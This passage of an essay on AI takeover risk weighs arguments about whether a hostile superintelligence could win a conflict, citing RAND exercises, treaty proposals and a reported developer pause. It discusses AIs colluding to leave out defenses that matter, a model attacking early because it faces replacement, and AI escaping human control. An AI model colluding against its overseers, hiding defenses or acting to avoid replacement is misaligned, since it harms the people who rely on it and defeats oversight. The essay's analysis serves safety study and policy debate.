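or about one in 400. If all five have the same flaw because their developers trained them in the same way, it is 30 percent. A reply to *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, a discussion of a scenario in which AI takes over, argues that the second figure is nearer the truth. Even hundreds of companies would be using similar methods and similar data. The reply adds that people would be relying on AIs to invent their defenses, and that AIs in league with the attacker could leave out the ones that mattered.

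Yudkowsky and Soares likewise expect the AIs to collude and leave people out. Kraus answers that developers would not have to align every system perfectly to prevent this. A plot that required thousands of AIs to stay silent could fail if a few of them reported it and people believed them. This is a good reason to want systems trained in substantially different ways, which the current industry doesn't provide.

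A balance of power among AIs might leave people unprotected, even if the AIs did not plot against them. So might an agreement among AIs to respect one another's property. People would be safer if some of the AIs were on their side and about as strong as the rest.

Much would depend on the attacker's strength. A superintelligence, as defined here, might be only slightly better than the best humans at most tasks, and if progress were gradual, such systems would come first. They would face all the delays described above, and people with good AI tools might be close to their equals. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that the first hostile systems might be no stronger than humanity, or weaker, and might attack anyway. It quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who suggests that a model facing replacement within months might have to act as soon as it had any chance. Such a model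 is in the same position as the AI with 5 units to lose. A failed attack by such a system could do terrible damage, but it would warn people before a stronger system arrived.

Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that people could act on them in time, because civil wars and revolutions often break out quickly once the rebels see a chance of winning. If a system were far more capable than all of civilization combined, warnings would hardly matter, and the second claim, that people would certainly lose, would become plausible. That claim is much less plausible for the first superintelligence than for a later one.

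### Fighting back and preventing the fight

RAND has studied what the United States could do once a hostile AI had already escaped human control. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior national security officials advising the president during a worldwide cyberattack by AI agents. The participants wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI, so they could not choose one until they knew who was responsible. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible if the culprit was an AI that had already spread so widely. They emphasized preparing beforehand most.

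In a separate RAND paper, Vermeer examined three last resorts that the United States might be able to use worldwide at short notice: electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude explosions, a global internet shutdown, and specialized AI that would hunt the hostile one. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), the study found none of them reliable, and the first could provoke nuclear retaliation. The exercise reflects participants' opinions about one invented scenario, and Vermeer left out more local measures. Together, the exercise and the paper still suggest that people are badly prepared today, but they don't show that people could never be prepared. Another RAND paper, discussed in *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, is more hopeful about protecting power grids and computer networks in advance. Defenses that worked against a superintelligence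 would also work against a government or company that used an obedient one to seize power.

Prevention starts from a much stronger position. Before anyone builds a superintelligence, people control the chip factories and the electricity, and governments can refuse permission to train it. There is no opponent yet who is better at strategy than they are. The chance of a disaster is roughly

$$P(\text{conflict}) \times P(\text{people lose} \mid \text{conflict}).$$

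The surer someone is that people would lose a conflict with a superintelligence, the more of their effort should go into preventing that conflict. If the chance of conflict is 20 percent and the chance that people would lose it is 90 percent, the chance of both is 18 percent. Doubling people's chance of winning through better defenses would reduce this only to 16 percent, while halving the chance of conflict would reduce it to 9 percent.

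Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty under which countries would monitor most of the world's advanced AI chips and shut down any research that could lead to superintelligence. Davis thought Bostrom's fears were exaggerated but did not object to rules that would stop AI research far short of human intelligence. In 2014 he expected that such rules need not affect any research in the foreseeable future, but they would affect a great deal of it now.

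Pebblebed's essay argues that the danger is too vague to justify measures like these, and that a world authority able to halt research would involve some despotism. Kraus thinks that even a small chance of extinction is too high, and that less drastic rules could help if alignment turns out to be fairly easy. The countries that matter also have to agree to a treaty. A member of the reading group on Bostrom's book recalled the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States offered to put nuclear technology under an international agency. The Soviet Union refused because it expected the other members to outvote it.

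Another member of the group argued that a ban on AI would be even harder to enforce than one on nuclear weapons, because a country could hide a few researchers and some computers in a basement. That was a reasonable worry in 2014. Training the most capable systems now takes enormous data centers filled with chips from a handful of companies, so a large project would be hard to hide. This could change if researchers learned to train equally capable systems with far fewer chips.

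Developers can also still stop by themselves. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that it had paused training of its most capable models for eleven days after one of them gained limited internet access, but competitors were free to carry on. Stopping will become more disruptive as businesses, hospitals and armies come to rely on AI, so people could lose the ability to prevent a conflict well before any AI is strong enough to win one.
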